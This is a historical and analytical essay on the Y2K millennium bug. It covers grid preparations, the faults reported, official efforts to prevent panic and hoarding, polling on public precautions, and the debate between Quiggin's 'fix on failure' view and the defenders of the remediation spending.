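NERC planned to leave more room for error than usual during the rollover. Utilities would run extra generators, including older ones with analog controls, and send less power over long distances, so that losing a line would matter less. They would also keep as many transmission lines as possible in service and put more people in control centers, power plants and important substations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission arranged backup satellite communications at every nuclear plant.

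The date made the job easier, because demand on a New Year's Eve that fell on a long weekend was usually only 40% to 50% of its yearly peak. For North America, that meant at most about 367,000 megawatts. Power companies had about 836,000 megawatts of capacity, so even after losing 15% of it they would have had nearly twice what customers needed. Some plants would have been closed for maintenance, and spare capacity in one region could not always reach another. Still, the same faults would have been much more dangerous on a hot weekday in July.

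Low demand was also a risk, because voltage and frequency rise when generators produce more electricity than customers use. Operators therefore could not simply run every available power plant. Customers' precautions could lower demand further, and some chemical companies were considering closing their plants over the rollover in case the power failed. A large customer that shut down without warning could disturb the grid almost as much as the sudden loss of a generator, so the power industry asked big customers to share their plans and keep to their normal holiday operations.

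On 31 December, NYISO, the operator of New York's grid, began its watch at 6 a.m., midnight in New Zealand. It stayed in constant contact with New York's utilities and neighbouring grids to check that their data was accurate.

### What went wrong

Most of the faults that appeared were of kinds engineers had come to expect from testing. The Senate special committee reported that several North American utilities had minor trouble synchronizing the clocks in their control-center computers. Seven US nuclear plants had minor faults in systems that did not affect safety, and staff fixed them quickly. In Knoxville, Tennessee, a utility printed hundreds of bills with payment dates in January 1900 or January 2099.

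Telephone bills also contained errors, as GAO's experts had thought possible. About 8,500 customers in Champaign, Illinois, received long-distance statements that appeared to be a century old. A few service interruptions also occurred, including a 30-minute power cut in Carson City, Nevada, and a loss of long-distance service for about three hours in parts of Montana. The committee listed these among its examples of Y2K problems but had not confirmed that dates caused them, and power and telephone networks also have local failures on ordinary days.

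In February 1999 the Senate special committee thought that parts of the electricity industry would probably fail and that local or regional blackouts were a real possibility, though it did not expect the whole grid to go down. NERC expected little effect on the power supply, and its forecast proved more accurate. NERC had results from equipment tests, while the committee judged mainly by how much remediation work remained. But most of the committee's figures dated from autumn 1998, when less than half of the work was complete, and the industry had ten more months after the committee's forecast to finish it.

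The lack of disruption on the night of the date change is weaker evidence that repairs saved telephone service, because GAO's experts had not expected basic calls to fail immediately even without repairs. Power companies had found at least a few control systems that might have shut down a generator. If they had missed some, low demand that night would have helped the grid keep running.

More trouble was reported on foreign networks, though the committee could not verify these cases either. Telephone switches failed in the Russian city of Orenburg and part of the Sverdlovsk region, and Pakistan's power authority had a series of spreading failures on its transmission lines. In Nigeria, telephone companies that were not ready had been deliberately disconnected, which kept them from causing trouble for others.

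## Telling the public without causing panic

Organisations would not pay for repairs unless they were worried about Y2K. But if households worried too, they might buy up shops' stock and withdraw their cash from banks, even if those businesses' computers worked. Officials therefore had to convince managers that the threat was serious while reassuring their customers, often in the same speech.

Clinton (1998) tried to inform the public without causing panic in his *Remarks on the Year 2000 Conversion Computer Problem* of 14 July 1998. He warned of "gaping holes" in business preparations and cited a Wells Fargo survey in which about half of the small firms that knew about the problem intended to do nothing. He also warned against overreaction and argued that people who believed they were hearing the full story would be far less likely to act in ways that hurt the economy.

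At a White House briefing the same day, John Koskinen of the President's Council said the job would be easier if everything were certain to stop, because then everybody would fix everything. Instead, he had to persuade towns and small companies to check all their equipment for the 1% or 2% of chips that might be faulty.

### How sensible precautions could cause a shortage

Banks lend out most of their deposits, so a run, in which too many customers want their cash at once, can empty even a sound bank. Anyone who sees a queue forming has a good reason to join it, even if they trust the bank's software.

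Shops and fuel suppliers have a similar weakness. The Spokesman-Review quoted Bruce Smith, who had worked in petroleum distribution for 38 years and called Y2K "the biggest joke that ever hit". Even he thought drivers could cause a temporary shortage, because the average car has only half a tank of fuel. Filling a million half-empty 15-gallon tanks in the same few days would take an extra 7.5 million gallons.

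Anderson described a British medical practice that searched its records for patients who depended on regular supplies of medication. It found more than 40 diabetics who would die without insulin, and several hundred people with asthma or heart disease who needed other drugs. The practice estimated that losing supplies for a month or two might kill twenty people, so it began to increase most of these patients' prescriptions from 30 days' supply to 90.

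It was prudent for one practice to prescribe three times the usual amount of medicine. If every practice had done so in the same month, demand would have tripled, although patients were taking no more medicine than before. Suppliers could not have responded quickly, because much of Britain's insulin came from Denmark and the United States. Prices could not have risen to discourage buyers either, because most drugs were on long-term fixed-price contracts. Anderson compared the situation to a famine, which often starts when people stockpile because they fear a shortage. In early 1999 he worried that the government might have to ration drugs, but it never had to. By December he thought it was too late for a rush, since patients typically waited six days to see a doctor.

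Companies could cause trouble in the same way. The Independent reported a survey by the consultancy Cap Gemini in which a fifth of companies already planned to stockpile essential raw materials. Economists told the newspaper that this could produce a small boom in 1999 and then a slump in 2000, when companies used up their stocks instead of ordering more. Such a slump would hurt the economy much as computer failures would, even if the computers kept working.

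### From alarm to reassurance

Koskinen could offer little reassurance in July 1998, when he said nobody had enough hard data to predict the outcome. He also complained that people thought the White House had brought him in to calm everybody down.

In 1999 the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, led by John Koskinen, paid more attention to consumers. In January it opened a telephone information line, which had taken more than 100,000 calls by mid-April. In May it turned to supplies of food and medicine and to the readiness of local communities. Koskinen told Congress in January that public overreaction was in some ways "our greatest challenge", and he repeated the point in November.

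Cathy Minehan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, likewise wrote in *Shared Responsibility* (1999) that if the Fed could get only one message across to the public, it would be not to panic. She also had to explain the Fed's order for extra currency, which people could easily take as a sign that it expected trouble. She said the order was not a recommendation to withdraw money. The real danger, in her view, was that people would withdraw more than was wise and then lose it or have it stolen.

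Alan Greenspan later called the risk of systemic computer failure "negligible", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *You're Y2-OK, I'm Y2-OK*. He was more worried that stockpiling would create bottlenecks, and wanted institutions to publish credible information about their repairs.

In November, Koskinen told Congress that 99% of the electricity supply and 99.6% of banks were ready (*Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999). Six days later, Clinton said he expected "no major national breakdowns" and no threat to Americans' savings or safety (*Remarks on Y2K Readiness and an Exchange With Reporters*, 1999).

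The calmer tone was partly meant to prevent hoarding, but it also reflected sixteen months of repairs and much better information. Clinton still warned small businesses and local governments not to wait for problems, and Koskinen still expected failures among organisations that had started late.

### How much food to keep at home

American organisations mostly compared Y2K to a storm. In March 1999, according to Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions*, the American Red Cross was advising people to store enough food and water for several days to a week, keep some extra cash, and fill their fuel tanks a day or so before 31 December. The Senate's Y2K committee was more cautious, suggesting that people keep copies of financial statements and saying nobody could yet answer basic questions about personal preparedness. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Y2K and Your Money*,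 a Fed official said people commonly prepare for a winter storm by buying a few more groceries and getting a little extra cash.

In November the President's Council settled on advising people to have at least three days' food and water for the long holiday weekend. Koskinen urged them to shop early, because even modest purchases could overwhelm suppliers if everyone made them at the last moment. The Red Cross's advice on petrol would have overwhelmed suppliers in this way if enough drivers had followed it.

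The British government discouraged stockpiling after a Sunday newspaper in December 1998 quoted Gwynneth Flower, the head of Action 2000, as suggesting that people stock up on long-life milk, tinned food and biscuits. *Move made to halt hoarding for 2000* (Arthur, 1998) reports that the Cabinet Office said that day there was "no reason to expect" disruption to supermarkets or essential services. Action 2000 called the newspaper report misleading and said nobody needed to consider stockpiling. A Cabinet Office spokesman added that any need for extra food had more to do with a holiday of 10 or 11 days than with computers.

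Robin Guenier of Taskforce 2000 thought "a little bit of panic might be a good idea", but said that changing the advice from one day to the next only damaged confidence.

Action 2000 still favoured alarm in April 1999, when its publicity chief, Elizabeth Allen, told The Register (1999) that "we have not frightened them enough" and promised shock tactics. The same month, a government minister told the House of Lords about a leaflet in which the banks assured customers that there would be plenty of banknotes and no need to hoard them (Hansard, 1999). Ministers then approved a reassuring leaflet for every home, according to The Independent's *All homes to receive `don't panic' leaflet on 2000 bug*. One of the ministers responsible for Y2K told the paper anonymously that he would not fly very far south or east on New Year's Eve.

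In November the government began sending a 24-page booklet to all 26 million British homes. BBC News' *Publicity campaign 'trivialises' Y2K* (1999) put the campaign's cost at £9.4 million, or about 36p a home. Margaret Beckett, the minister in charge, said stockpiling food could cause shortages. Guenier replied that it was a waste to spend so much telling people not to panic when nobody was panicking.

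### Those who expected collapse

Officials were also competing with predictions of "the end of the world as we know it", or "TEOTWAWKI". Woudhuysen (1999) wrote in *Y2K; or, Remembering one of the Great IT Panics* that the bug had given American survivalists an excuse to stockpile water and guns, and had given publishers books to sell on surviving the chaos. Gallup's *Most Americans Calm And Collected* mentions reports of people building bunkers.

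Some mainstream forecasters were gloomy too. Edward Yardeni, the chief economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance of a worldwide recession at 70%, according to the Atlanta Fed. Anderson was sceptical of the wilder claims, but in 1996 he bought a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well, partly because of Y2K. By December 1999 the well had broken and he wasn't sure he would bother to fix it.

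Koskinen answered the rumours one by one. He told Congress that nuclear weapons could not launch themselves because a launch required human action. He also said the government was not planning to use the date change to take control of important institutions.

Anderson was still worried that officials themselves might panic. Under an old British civil-defence scheme, every telephone had a priority level, and the government could cut off ordinary subscribers in an emergency. If it had done so at midnight to keep the lines clear, he argued, people would have concluded that the doomsayers were right. The power companies also depended on telephone links, so cutting off subscribers might eventually have caused real failures.

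### What people planned and what they did

Gallup polled Americans about Y2K five times between December 1998 and December 1999. The table shows some of the results (Gallup, 1999). The last four rows give the share who, when the interviewer suggested a precaution, said they had taken it or planned to.

| | Dec 1998 | Mar 1999 | Aug 1999 | Nov 1999 | Dec 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected major problems | 34% | 21% | 11% | 12% | 7% |
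| Store food and water | 26% | 39% | 36% | 40% | 42% |
| Withdraw a large amount of cash | 31% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 21% |
| Withdraw all their money | 16% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Buy a generator or wood stove | 17% | 24% | 14% | 13% | 12% |

People became less afraid of Y2K but more likely to store food. Tins are cheap and useful whatever happens, and the Red Cross and later the President's Council recommended storing some. In a December poll of 515 people in the Chicago area, 34% planned to store food and 40% bottled water. Many expected no computer trouble but wanted to be prepared in case other people emptied the supermarkets (Los Angeles Times' *Poll Finds Chicago Residents Anxious About Y2K Woes*). If enough people reason this way, they can cause a run on the shops even though hardly anyone believes in the original danger.

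People's answers depended heavily on how Gallup asked the question. When Gallup let people describe their plans in their own words in December, only 20% mentioned storing food, 3% mentioned withdrawing cash, and 51% planned nothing. In August, 51% said they would get confirmation of their bank balances and other records when Gallup suggested it, but only 8% had thought of it themselves.

Surveys that asked about withdrawing "extra" cash gave higher figures than those that asked about a "large amount". The share of consumers likely to withdraw extra cash fell from 62% in March to 44% in December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As Y2K Fears Subside, So Do Cash Demands* (1999). The March figure appears to come from Gallup's *Y2K and the Banking Industry* (1999), a survey of 2,653 adults. In December, more than half of those who might withdraw money planned to take less than $500. Surveys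 by Brittain Associates, reported in American Banker's *Y2K Poll*, found no such decline between March and September. About one household in three still planned to hold extra cash, although the share worried about banking problems had fallen from 23% to 15%.

Most people left their money in the bank. Six days before the rollover, the Los Angeles Times found that withdrawals were within the normal range for the holidays. At Bank of America they were up about 10%, compared with the usual holiday increase of 7% to 10%. Banks had more than doubled the cash in their vaults in three months, and most of it was still there. U.S. Bancorp staff tried to talk customers out of large withdrawals. Currency in circulation was growing about twice as fast as normal, but bankers thought much of the demand came from abroad.

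The International Y2K Cooperation Center recorded that American food and drug sales, and the growth of wholesalers' stocks, were well above normal at the end of 1999. The Center concluded that there had been no significant panic, despite this stockpiling and at least one bank that closed for a day after running out of cash.

When YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over about Y2K many years later, only 7% remembered their family stockpiling supplies and 9% remembered withdrawing cash. These figures may be too low, because some respondents were small children at the time and few people would remember buying a dozen extra tins. Even so, they suggest that many of the 42% who told Gallup they would store food bought very little or nothing.

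### Did detailed facts calm people?

The IY2KCC believed there had been no panic because detailed reports of which systems were ready, and what would happen if the others failed, had reassured the public in a way that "bland assurances" had not. One of its 18 lessons was "Facts build confidence". Where officials published too little, rumours spread, and in some countries it was hard to change people's minds afterwards.

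Detail probably helps, because readers can check specific claims and are more likely to believe a report that admits some bad news. Koskinen made this argument about companies' reports on themselves. He said that if companies had been free to report dishonestly, they would all have claimed to be ready much earlier and avoided months of bad publicity.

The UK Government reached a similar conclusion. It released information steadily through 1999 because a single campaign at the end of the year might have caused alarm, and it thought that claiming there was no cause for worry would have been less convincing. Its best example of information released too late was air travel. The International Civil Aviation Organisation, a UN agency, did not open its website on airport and airline readiness to the public until December 1999, and stories about falling aircraft continued to appear.

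The share of Americans who told Gallup they planned to avoid flying was 47% in December 1998 and 51% a year later, while the share who thought air traffic control would fail fell from 46% to 27%. Many people must therefore have had other reasons to avoid flying. Terrorism may have been one, since 61% told Gallup just before New Year's Eve that an attack on the United States was likely.

It is harder for the IY2KCC to explain when fear declined. The share of Americans who expected major problems fell from 34% to 21% between December 1998 and early March 1999, the largest drop between any two of the polls. The facts published at that time were not very reassuring. Power companies reported in January that they were less than half finished, and on 2 March, three days before Gallup began its interviews, the Senate committee said it had found no convincing evidence that the problem was well under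 control. The share hardly moved in the autumn, when the readiness figures were far better.

To Anderson, the British government's message sounded like "Nothing can possibly go wrong", followed by an excuse in case something did. He thought people distrusted official publicity so much that ministers would have done better to keep quiet. Yet the government's monthly surveys found little public concern throughout the year, although more than 90% of people had heard of the millennium bug (Hansard (1999)). Ministers claimed some of the credit for this. If Anderson described the message accurately, its bland assurances did no obvious harm.

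Anderson's own explanation was boredom, after the failures predicted for 1 January and 9 September 1999 did not happen. Journalists had given his warnings of 1997 and 1998 enormous coverage but found his later reassurance dull. The lack of failures in January could help explain the early drop in American concern, but the lack of failures in September had a less consistent effect. Between August and November, the share of Americans who thought banking systems would fail fell from 48% to 38%, but the share who expected major problems overall did not fall. Americans also kept hearing about Y2K, and the share who had heard "a great deal" about it rose from 39% to 67% over the year.

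Most people may also never have been frightened enough to panic. Even in December 1998, only 14% of Americans expected major problems in their own lives. The banks' large stocks of cash would have helped too, since customers who can withdraw money at any time have less reason to rush.

Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000) reports a 28 December poll in which 59% of Americans called the Y2K warnings a necessary precaution and 38% called them an unnecessary overreaction. In the same poll, 63% said they were unlikely to take any precautions themselves.

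## Was the threat real, and did the repairs work?

In December 1999, 38% of Americans called the Y2K warnings an overreaction, and that view soon became more common. *The Y2K scare*, by the Australian economist Quiggin (2004), cites a survey from 2000 in which 63% of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers thought Y2K had been mostly hype.

Debate about Y2K has tended to conflate three claims. The first is that the date faults were real and made unrepaired software go wrong. The second, much bolder, is that without repairs the faults would have stopped banks, power or other essential services across whole countries. The third, also disputed, is that the repairs were worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A broken cash register is good evidence for the first claim but almost no evidence for the other two.

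### What went wrong

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem listed faults in the United States and about 70 other countries and territories. One fault, at a bank that handled electronic transfers for Medicare, delayed $50 million in payments by a day. Healthcare providers also submitted Medicare claims dated 1900 or 2099, and one contractor received about 11,000 of them. Duplicate card charges in early January came from shops that had not installed a free update to their payment software.

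The Pentagon's satellite ground station failed because of a bad Y2K repair, according to Thomas. The station could not process any data for two and a half hours, and for several days afterwards it handled only a small amount of data from five satellites.

The most harmful case in Thomas's account happened in Britain, where nine hospitals used a computer system called PathLAN to assess pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, which rises with the mother's age. The system had worked for ten years, but from January 2000 it got the women's dates of birth wrong. More than 150 women received incorrect results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

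Some faults are easy to attribute to Y2K because the result is wrong by exactly a century. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a late film, which is $2.50 a day for 36,500 days. A South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. The payroll program at Berlin's German Opera calculated the age of a child born in 1995 as 95, presumably because it subtracted 95 from 00 and lost the minus sign. It then stopped the parents' family subsidy.

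Many other cases have no such signature. The Senate committee could not confirm that Y2K had caused every incident on its list. The list even includes an emergency telephone system in Minneapolis that failed on 30 January during an upgrade, and a clothing chain that went bankrupt partly because of its Y2K spending. In Milwaukee, a Y2K update filled the telephone directory's government pages with errors.

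Thomas's list has similar weaknesses. It includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, based on a news page that has since disappeared. That figure looks doubtful. The Senate committee recorded only minor faults at American plants and trouble with non-critical computers at two Spanish plants, though it did report that a Ukrainian plant lost 45% of its output.

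Surveys suggest that small faults were common. Quiggin quotes the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion as saying that over 70% of companies had reported Y2K glitches before the rollover. Afterwards, about 5% of private firms in Britain and 15% of small businesses in France reported problems, according to Deseret News. The surveys probably used different definitions of a glitch, so these figures don't show that the rate fell from 70% to 5%. But together with the hundred-year errors, they show that the faults existed and that most companies could have one without the public noticing. Quiggin's argument starts from this second point.

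### Quiggin's case against the spending

Quiggin had made much the same argument in the *Australian Financial Review* in 1998 and 1999, so he was not relying on hindsight. He pointed out that computers had always made mistakes and organisations were used to working around them. Where a failure would be intolerable, engineers installed independent backups or designed equipment to fail safely. Railway crossing gates, for example, drop when the power goes off.

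He also thought date calculations were so notoriously error-prone that no competent designer would let anything vital depend on them. A device that needed the right date would have failed as soon as someone changed its battery. Leap years must have caused wrong dates in business software since the 1960s, and hardly anyone had heard about it.

Quiggin looked for evidence in the countries and firms that had prepared least. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. That November, the British group Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Governments in Eastern Europe had more pressing problems and, by Quiggin's account, almost entirely ignored Y2K. Surveys had suggested that many of the more than 23 million small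 businesses in the United States were not ready. None of these countries or firms suffered serious disruption.

Quiggin concluded that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K had been wasted. He accepted that a few mission-critical systems needed repair in advance. For nearly everything else he recommended "fix on failure", which means repairing a system only if it fails.

To explain why so few organisations did this, Quiggin looked at who would get the blame:

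| Manager's choice | If little goes wrong | If something serious goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repair everything in advance | The repairs get the credit | The manager can show that they tried |
| Fix on failure | The company saves money, for which the manager gets modest thanks | The manager gets the blame, and the company probably gets sued |

Under these conditions, a manager would repair everything even if privately convinced that the risk was small. John Koskinen of the President's Council described the same pressure, though he was defending the repairs. He told the Office of International Information Programs that after a major failure, no executive could have answered, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right." Umpleby, who wrote a post-mortem on Y2K, mentions the manager of a large British project who expected only small effects but kept quiet about it because the project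 needed the support of worried executives.

Earlier, the incentives had discouraged people from pushing for repairs. In 1986 Anderson worked at a bank that had chosen new accounting software with two-digit years. His manager warned that the software would begin to fail in 1999, after at most a few years of full use. Senior management replied furiously that the board had approved the plan and would tolerate no opposition, and the manager resigned. The bank eventually spent a fortune on the problem.

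Fear of blame could have led managers to spend too much, but it does not show that they did, because they would have been just as afraid if the danger had been real.

### Was 1999 a fair sample?

Quiggin thought the evidence for fix on failure was already decisive by the middle of 1999. Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% later in 2000. On those figures, about 1.9 failures would follow in 2000 for every one in 1999 (65 ÷ 35). Quiggin knew of no critical system that had failed in 1999, so he argued that the best estimate for 2000 was no critical failures, even if everybody stopped repairing.

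The arithmetic is correct, but the count of zero is less certain than it looks. Suppose conditions in 1999 would have produced three critical failures on average. If the failures were independent, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. The average for the following period would then be 3 × 1.9, or between five and six. Date faults were also not independent, because identical equipment could fail together.

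A bigger difficulty is that failures in 1999 were a guide to later ones only if both were of the same kind. The systems that handled 2000 dates during 1999 were mainly those that worked with future dates, such as budgeting and booking systems and those that tracked expiry dates. A controller that read only the current date could not fail until the rollover. Gartner's own chart, which the Senate committee reprinted, showed a separate spike for embedded systems at that point. The lack of trouble in 1999 was therefore much stronger evidence about accounting software than about factory equipment.

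Banks fell in between. Anderson's former manager had worked out that the bank's 180-day deposits would go wrong in July 1999, 180 days before the rollover, followed by the 90-day deposits in October and ordinary accounts at midnight on 31 December. A bank that had done nothing would have had a clear warning, but replacing the accounting software had taken four years.

Quiggin's inference also depended on repairs that organisations had already made, so it could help them decide whether to continue in 1999, but not whether they should have started in 1996. The US was spending about $30 billion a year by then, so stopping on 1 July 1999 would have saved roughly $15 billion of the $100 billion total.

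Gartner's estimate also causes problems for the other side. It implied that most failures were still to come, with a peak in the middle of 2000 and some trouble lasting until 2003. A *Computer Weekly* article in January 2000 suggested that only 5% of the problems had appeared and listed 16 more critical dates that year. The expected failures never came, which makes the 35% figure a shaky basis for any forecast.

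### How the late starters got through

Italy is the hardest case for defenders of the spending to explain. Analog equipment may be why many developing countries avoided trouble, but computers were common in Italy. Quiggin argued that countries relying on old mainframes should have had more trouble than the United States, because old programs were the most likely to contain two-digit years.

The Senate committee admitted that the quiet rollover abroad was "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations. Outsiders had known little about how far other countries depended on computers or how ready they were. In the last two months of 1999, many countries had done more than anyone realised, using tools and findings from countries that had started earlier. Multinational companies had repaired their foreign plants and pressed local suppliers to do the same. Some operators had switched to manual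 control or kept extra staff on duty over the rollover to deal with faults quickly.

Thomas adds that early customers had made suppliers correct their products, and according to The Conversation, software companies distributed their patches worldwide. An Italian office could, perhaps unknowingly, receive a repair that an American customer had demanded.

Italy had also spent a good deal of money. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (IY2KCC) compared 50 countries by dividing each one's estimated Y2K spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, which it used because the number of computer systems was unknown. Italy spent $2.5 billion and had 26 million lines, or about $97 a line. The table shows some of the results alongside faults from the Senate committee's list.

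| Country | IY2KCC spending index, 1999 | Some reported faults |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | $318 | Cash registers, hospital equipment, internet banking |
| United States | About $195 | Medicare payments, wind-shear alerts, utility bills |
| Italy | $97 | Court computers, 20 small-town governments, telephone billing |
| Venezuela | $38 | A laboratory analyser, temperature monitoring at an aluminium plant |
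| Bulgaria | $2 | Internet servers |

The IY2KCC used the index to argue that countries had differed less than critics thought, and that those most dependent on technology had spent proportionately more. But Sweden's figure is about 160 times Bulgaria's. Part of the gap must reflect wages, since Bulgarian programmers cost far less than Swedish ones. Telephones are also a rough proxy for computers.

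The index also leaves out spending before 1999, which makes late starters' spending look higher relative to that of early starters. Including the whole $100 billion would raise the American figure from $195 to about $580 a line. Italy's figure would rise much less if most of its work took place in 1999. Italy may therefore have spent closer to a sixth than a half as much per line as the United States, which is much less but still far from nothing.

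Countries also hid some of their failures. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, told the Senate that people abroad had been embarrassed about their Y2K problems and that some had later denied them. The lists are therefore incomplete, but a country could hardly have hidden the failure of its banking system.

The committee reported that organisations abroad had set their clocks back, which supports both sides. They would not have needed to do this unless the faults were real, but this very cheap measure was enough to get them past the rollover.

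Quiggin replied that if Italy could wait and benefit from American tools and findings, Australia could have done so too, instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. This is a good point for a fairly small country, but waiting would not have worked for everyone, because somebody had to find the faults and pay for the first tools. Koskinen said US agencies had started coordinated work in 1995 and were still busy in the middle of 1999. He thought large banks that waited until early 1999 would never have finished.

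The comparison does not always favour the skeptics. In *Rankin On Thursday*, the New Zealand columnist Rankin pointed to The Gambia, where the Senate committee recorded power cuts and failures in transport, customs, tax and treasury systems. Rankin thought one such country was enough to prove that the problem existed. That is true if the dates caused the failures, but one country doesn't show how many others would have suffered in the same way.

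### Anderson's survey of Cambridge

Hardly any large organisation published what it found in its own systems. Cambridge University was an exception because Anderson wrote up the results three weeks before the rollover.

He had begun as a moderate pessimist. In July 1998 he told the university's departments that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as a power failure lasting more than 48 hours. He put the chance of local utility failures at 15%, of indirect damage from business failures overseas at 60%, and of no measurable harm to the economy at 20%.

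The university then had about 7,000 staff, and its departments, institutes and colleges did everything from treating patients to running what were in effect hotels. Anderson thought this made them a useful sample of small and medium-sized organisations. After they had tested their systems or asked the suppliers, they reported that most were fine. The rest fell into five groups:

| Result | Examples |
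|---|---|
| Someone had to reset the date after New Year | Mostly PCs, with some pH meters and surveying instruments |
| The system would fail in a way its users thought unimportant | A heart recorder that would print the wrong date |
| Only the researchers who had built the equipment would suffer | Home-made scientific instruments |
| The system would have failed without a supplier's patch, which arrived in time | Nuclear magnetic resonance scanners |
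| The system would fail and had no patch, so the university replaced it | Radiation counters, two door-access systems, three burglar alarms |

Anderson concluded that none of the faults would have seriously affected the university if everyone had ignored them until January. If an electronic door failed, a locksmith could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. He called the university's effort "instructive rather than effective" and thought the average small business owner who did nothing was behaving quite rationally.

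This is strong evidence that an organisation like Cambridge could have waited. Anderson had expected worse, and he published before the rollover. The departments had more reason to exaggerate their problems than to hide them, because some hoped for new equipment.

But the survey assumes that the suppliers did their part. If Cambridge alone had done nothing, it could still have obtained the patches for its scanners in January, but those patches might not have existed if nobody had worked on Y2K.

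The university was also unusually good at coping with interruptions. It could send students home and move a term's lectures to the summer, as it had done during outbreaks of plague. Anderson's laboratory issued only 200 to 300 cheques a month, which staff could have written by hand. He did not extend his conclusion to banks and stock markets, where he knew of systems that firms could not trade without and might not be able to repair quickly.

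### What a quiet rollover could prove

On 1 January 2000, both sides of the Y2K debate claimed to have been right, and a simple calculation shows why neither could persuade the other. Suppose that unrepaired systems were either "fragile" and would have failed seriously, or "robust" and would have had only minor failures. An undecided person would give each view a 50% chance. The probabilities below are illustrative and do not come from data.

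| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if systems were fragile | Chance of seeing it if systems were robust |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired systems run quietly | 90% | 98% |
| Unrepaired systems run quietly | 20% | 90% |

Good repairs would produce a quiet rollover even if the systems had been fragile, so a quiet rollover is only weak evidence that they were robust. If the chance of a quiet rollover was 98% with robust systems and 90% with fragile systems that had been repaired, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the systems were robust from 50% to 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.90), or about 52%.

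The second result is far more useful, because fragile systems would probably have failed without repairs. This is why Quiggin relied on Italy and small firms rather than the quiet night in New York. If the observer sees both results and treats them as independent, the calculation gives (0.98 × 0.90) ÷ (0.98 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20), or 83%.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the supposedly unrepaired systems had received patches, late repairs or a clock change. They would then have a 69% chance of running without trouble if systems were fragile, and about a 96% chance if they were robust. The final probability that they were robust falls from 83% to 60%. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much work Italy and the others had really done, which nobody investigated properly.

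Some individual systems are better documented. In Kazakhstan, the controls for air conditioning and lifts in government buildings failed because nobody had installed the manufacturer's upgrades. A small trucking firm in Portland could not open its accounts for a similar reason. These failures were real but limited. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because a firm that skipped its upgrades and had no trouble would never have appeared on a list of failures.

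Setting clocks forward on unrepaired systems came closer to an experiment. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down so that nobody could get in or out, and the time clocks used to calculate pay stopped working. Thomas also reports that when a Swedish nuclear utility tried the new date in 1998, its computers shut down the reactor, though he took this case from a website. Los Angeles County reviewed thousands of systems and estimated that about 60% would have stopped, leaving it unable to pay its staff or people on benefits.

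Koskinen went further, saying that if all work had stopped two years before the rollover, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January, banks would have struggled to calculate what they were owed, and telephone and some power systems would have deteriorated over time. He had talked to many experts, but he had also led the effort he was defending. The tests make his claim about payrolls and finance believable. They give much less support to claims of national blackouts, since most power equipment did not depend on the date.

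Even a correct forecast of this sort would not refute Quiggin, because it describes what would happen if nobody repaired anything. Under his policy, people would start repairs as soon as a system failed.

### When it made sense to wait

Checking and repairing systems in advance is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected loss, which is the chance of a fault multiplied by the cost of the failure. Suppose a shop has a 5% chance of a fault that would cost it $2,000. The expected loss is $100, so paying a consultant $500 to check would not be worthwhile. If the same fault would cost a bank $1 million, the expected loss is $50,000 and the $500 check is well worth paying for.

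Fix on failure also requires someone to notice the failure. A broken cash register is obvious, but PathLAN kept printing believable results. By the time anyone noticed the error, a repair could not help the women who had already received the wrong advice.

There must also be enough people to do the repairs. If a company has 100 faulty programs and can fix two a day, it can easily keep up with failures spread over a year. If all 100 fail on the same morning, the last one will be out of use for 50 working days. The company can't hire extra help if other companies are in the same position.

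Anderson's favourite evidence for resilience is the IRA bomb at Bishopsgate in the early 1990s, which destroyed the computer systems of hundreds of London firms. Sellers of backup services had predicted that companies could not survive such a loss, but nobody reported a firm going out of business. However, these firms could buy replacements from suppliers that were unharmed, whereas Y2K could have hit customers and suppliers together.

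Twenty-five years later, Quiggin still held in *Y2K* that most organisations should have waited to fix their systems until they failed, except for mission-critical ones. He wrote that the official American report had concluded that this approach, known as "fix on failure", was right for small businesses. The passage he had quoted in 2004 is more cautious. It says that firms could fix most problems without inconveniencing anyone, and that it was hard to know how many small businesses had been affected.

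Several programmers disagreed with Quiggin in the comments. One had worked on software for medical laboratories and found faults that could have affected a company serving millions of patients in Queensland. Blood samples spoil, some tests are urgent, and each hour of failure would have added to the backlog. Quiggin replied that the work had been a success in such large organisations. His own experience was on the board of a government body that mainly published reports, where the official advice included checking the microwave ovens.

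By this point the two sides' positions were fairly close. The case for early repair is strong for banks, large payrolls, hospital laboratories and dangerous machinery, where failures would have been expensive, hard to notice or slow to fix. Quiggin and Anderson were probably right that most of the checking was unnecessary for small firms and ordinary office equipment. But no one knows how the hundreds of billions were divided between these groups, so we can't say whether most of the money was wasted.

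### The evaluation nobody carried out

The organisers had little interest in finding out what the repairs had achieved. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 made inaction too risky. That is a fair defence of the decision, but it doesn't measure what the money achieved. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* complained that the committee's report did not look deeply into the question. Australia's official account of its program ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs and benefits.

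Other defenders relied on their knowledge of the software trade. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a column in Communications of the ACM, suggests that 99% of the money spent on fixing Y2K was probably well spent, because it is hard to waste money correcting a real fault. This overlooks the cost of checking systems that turned out to have no fault, and such checks were most of Cambridge's work.

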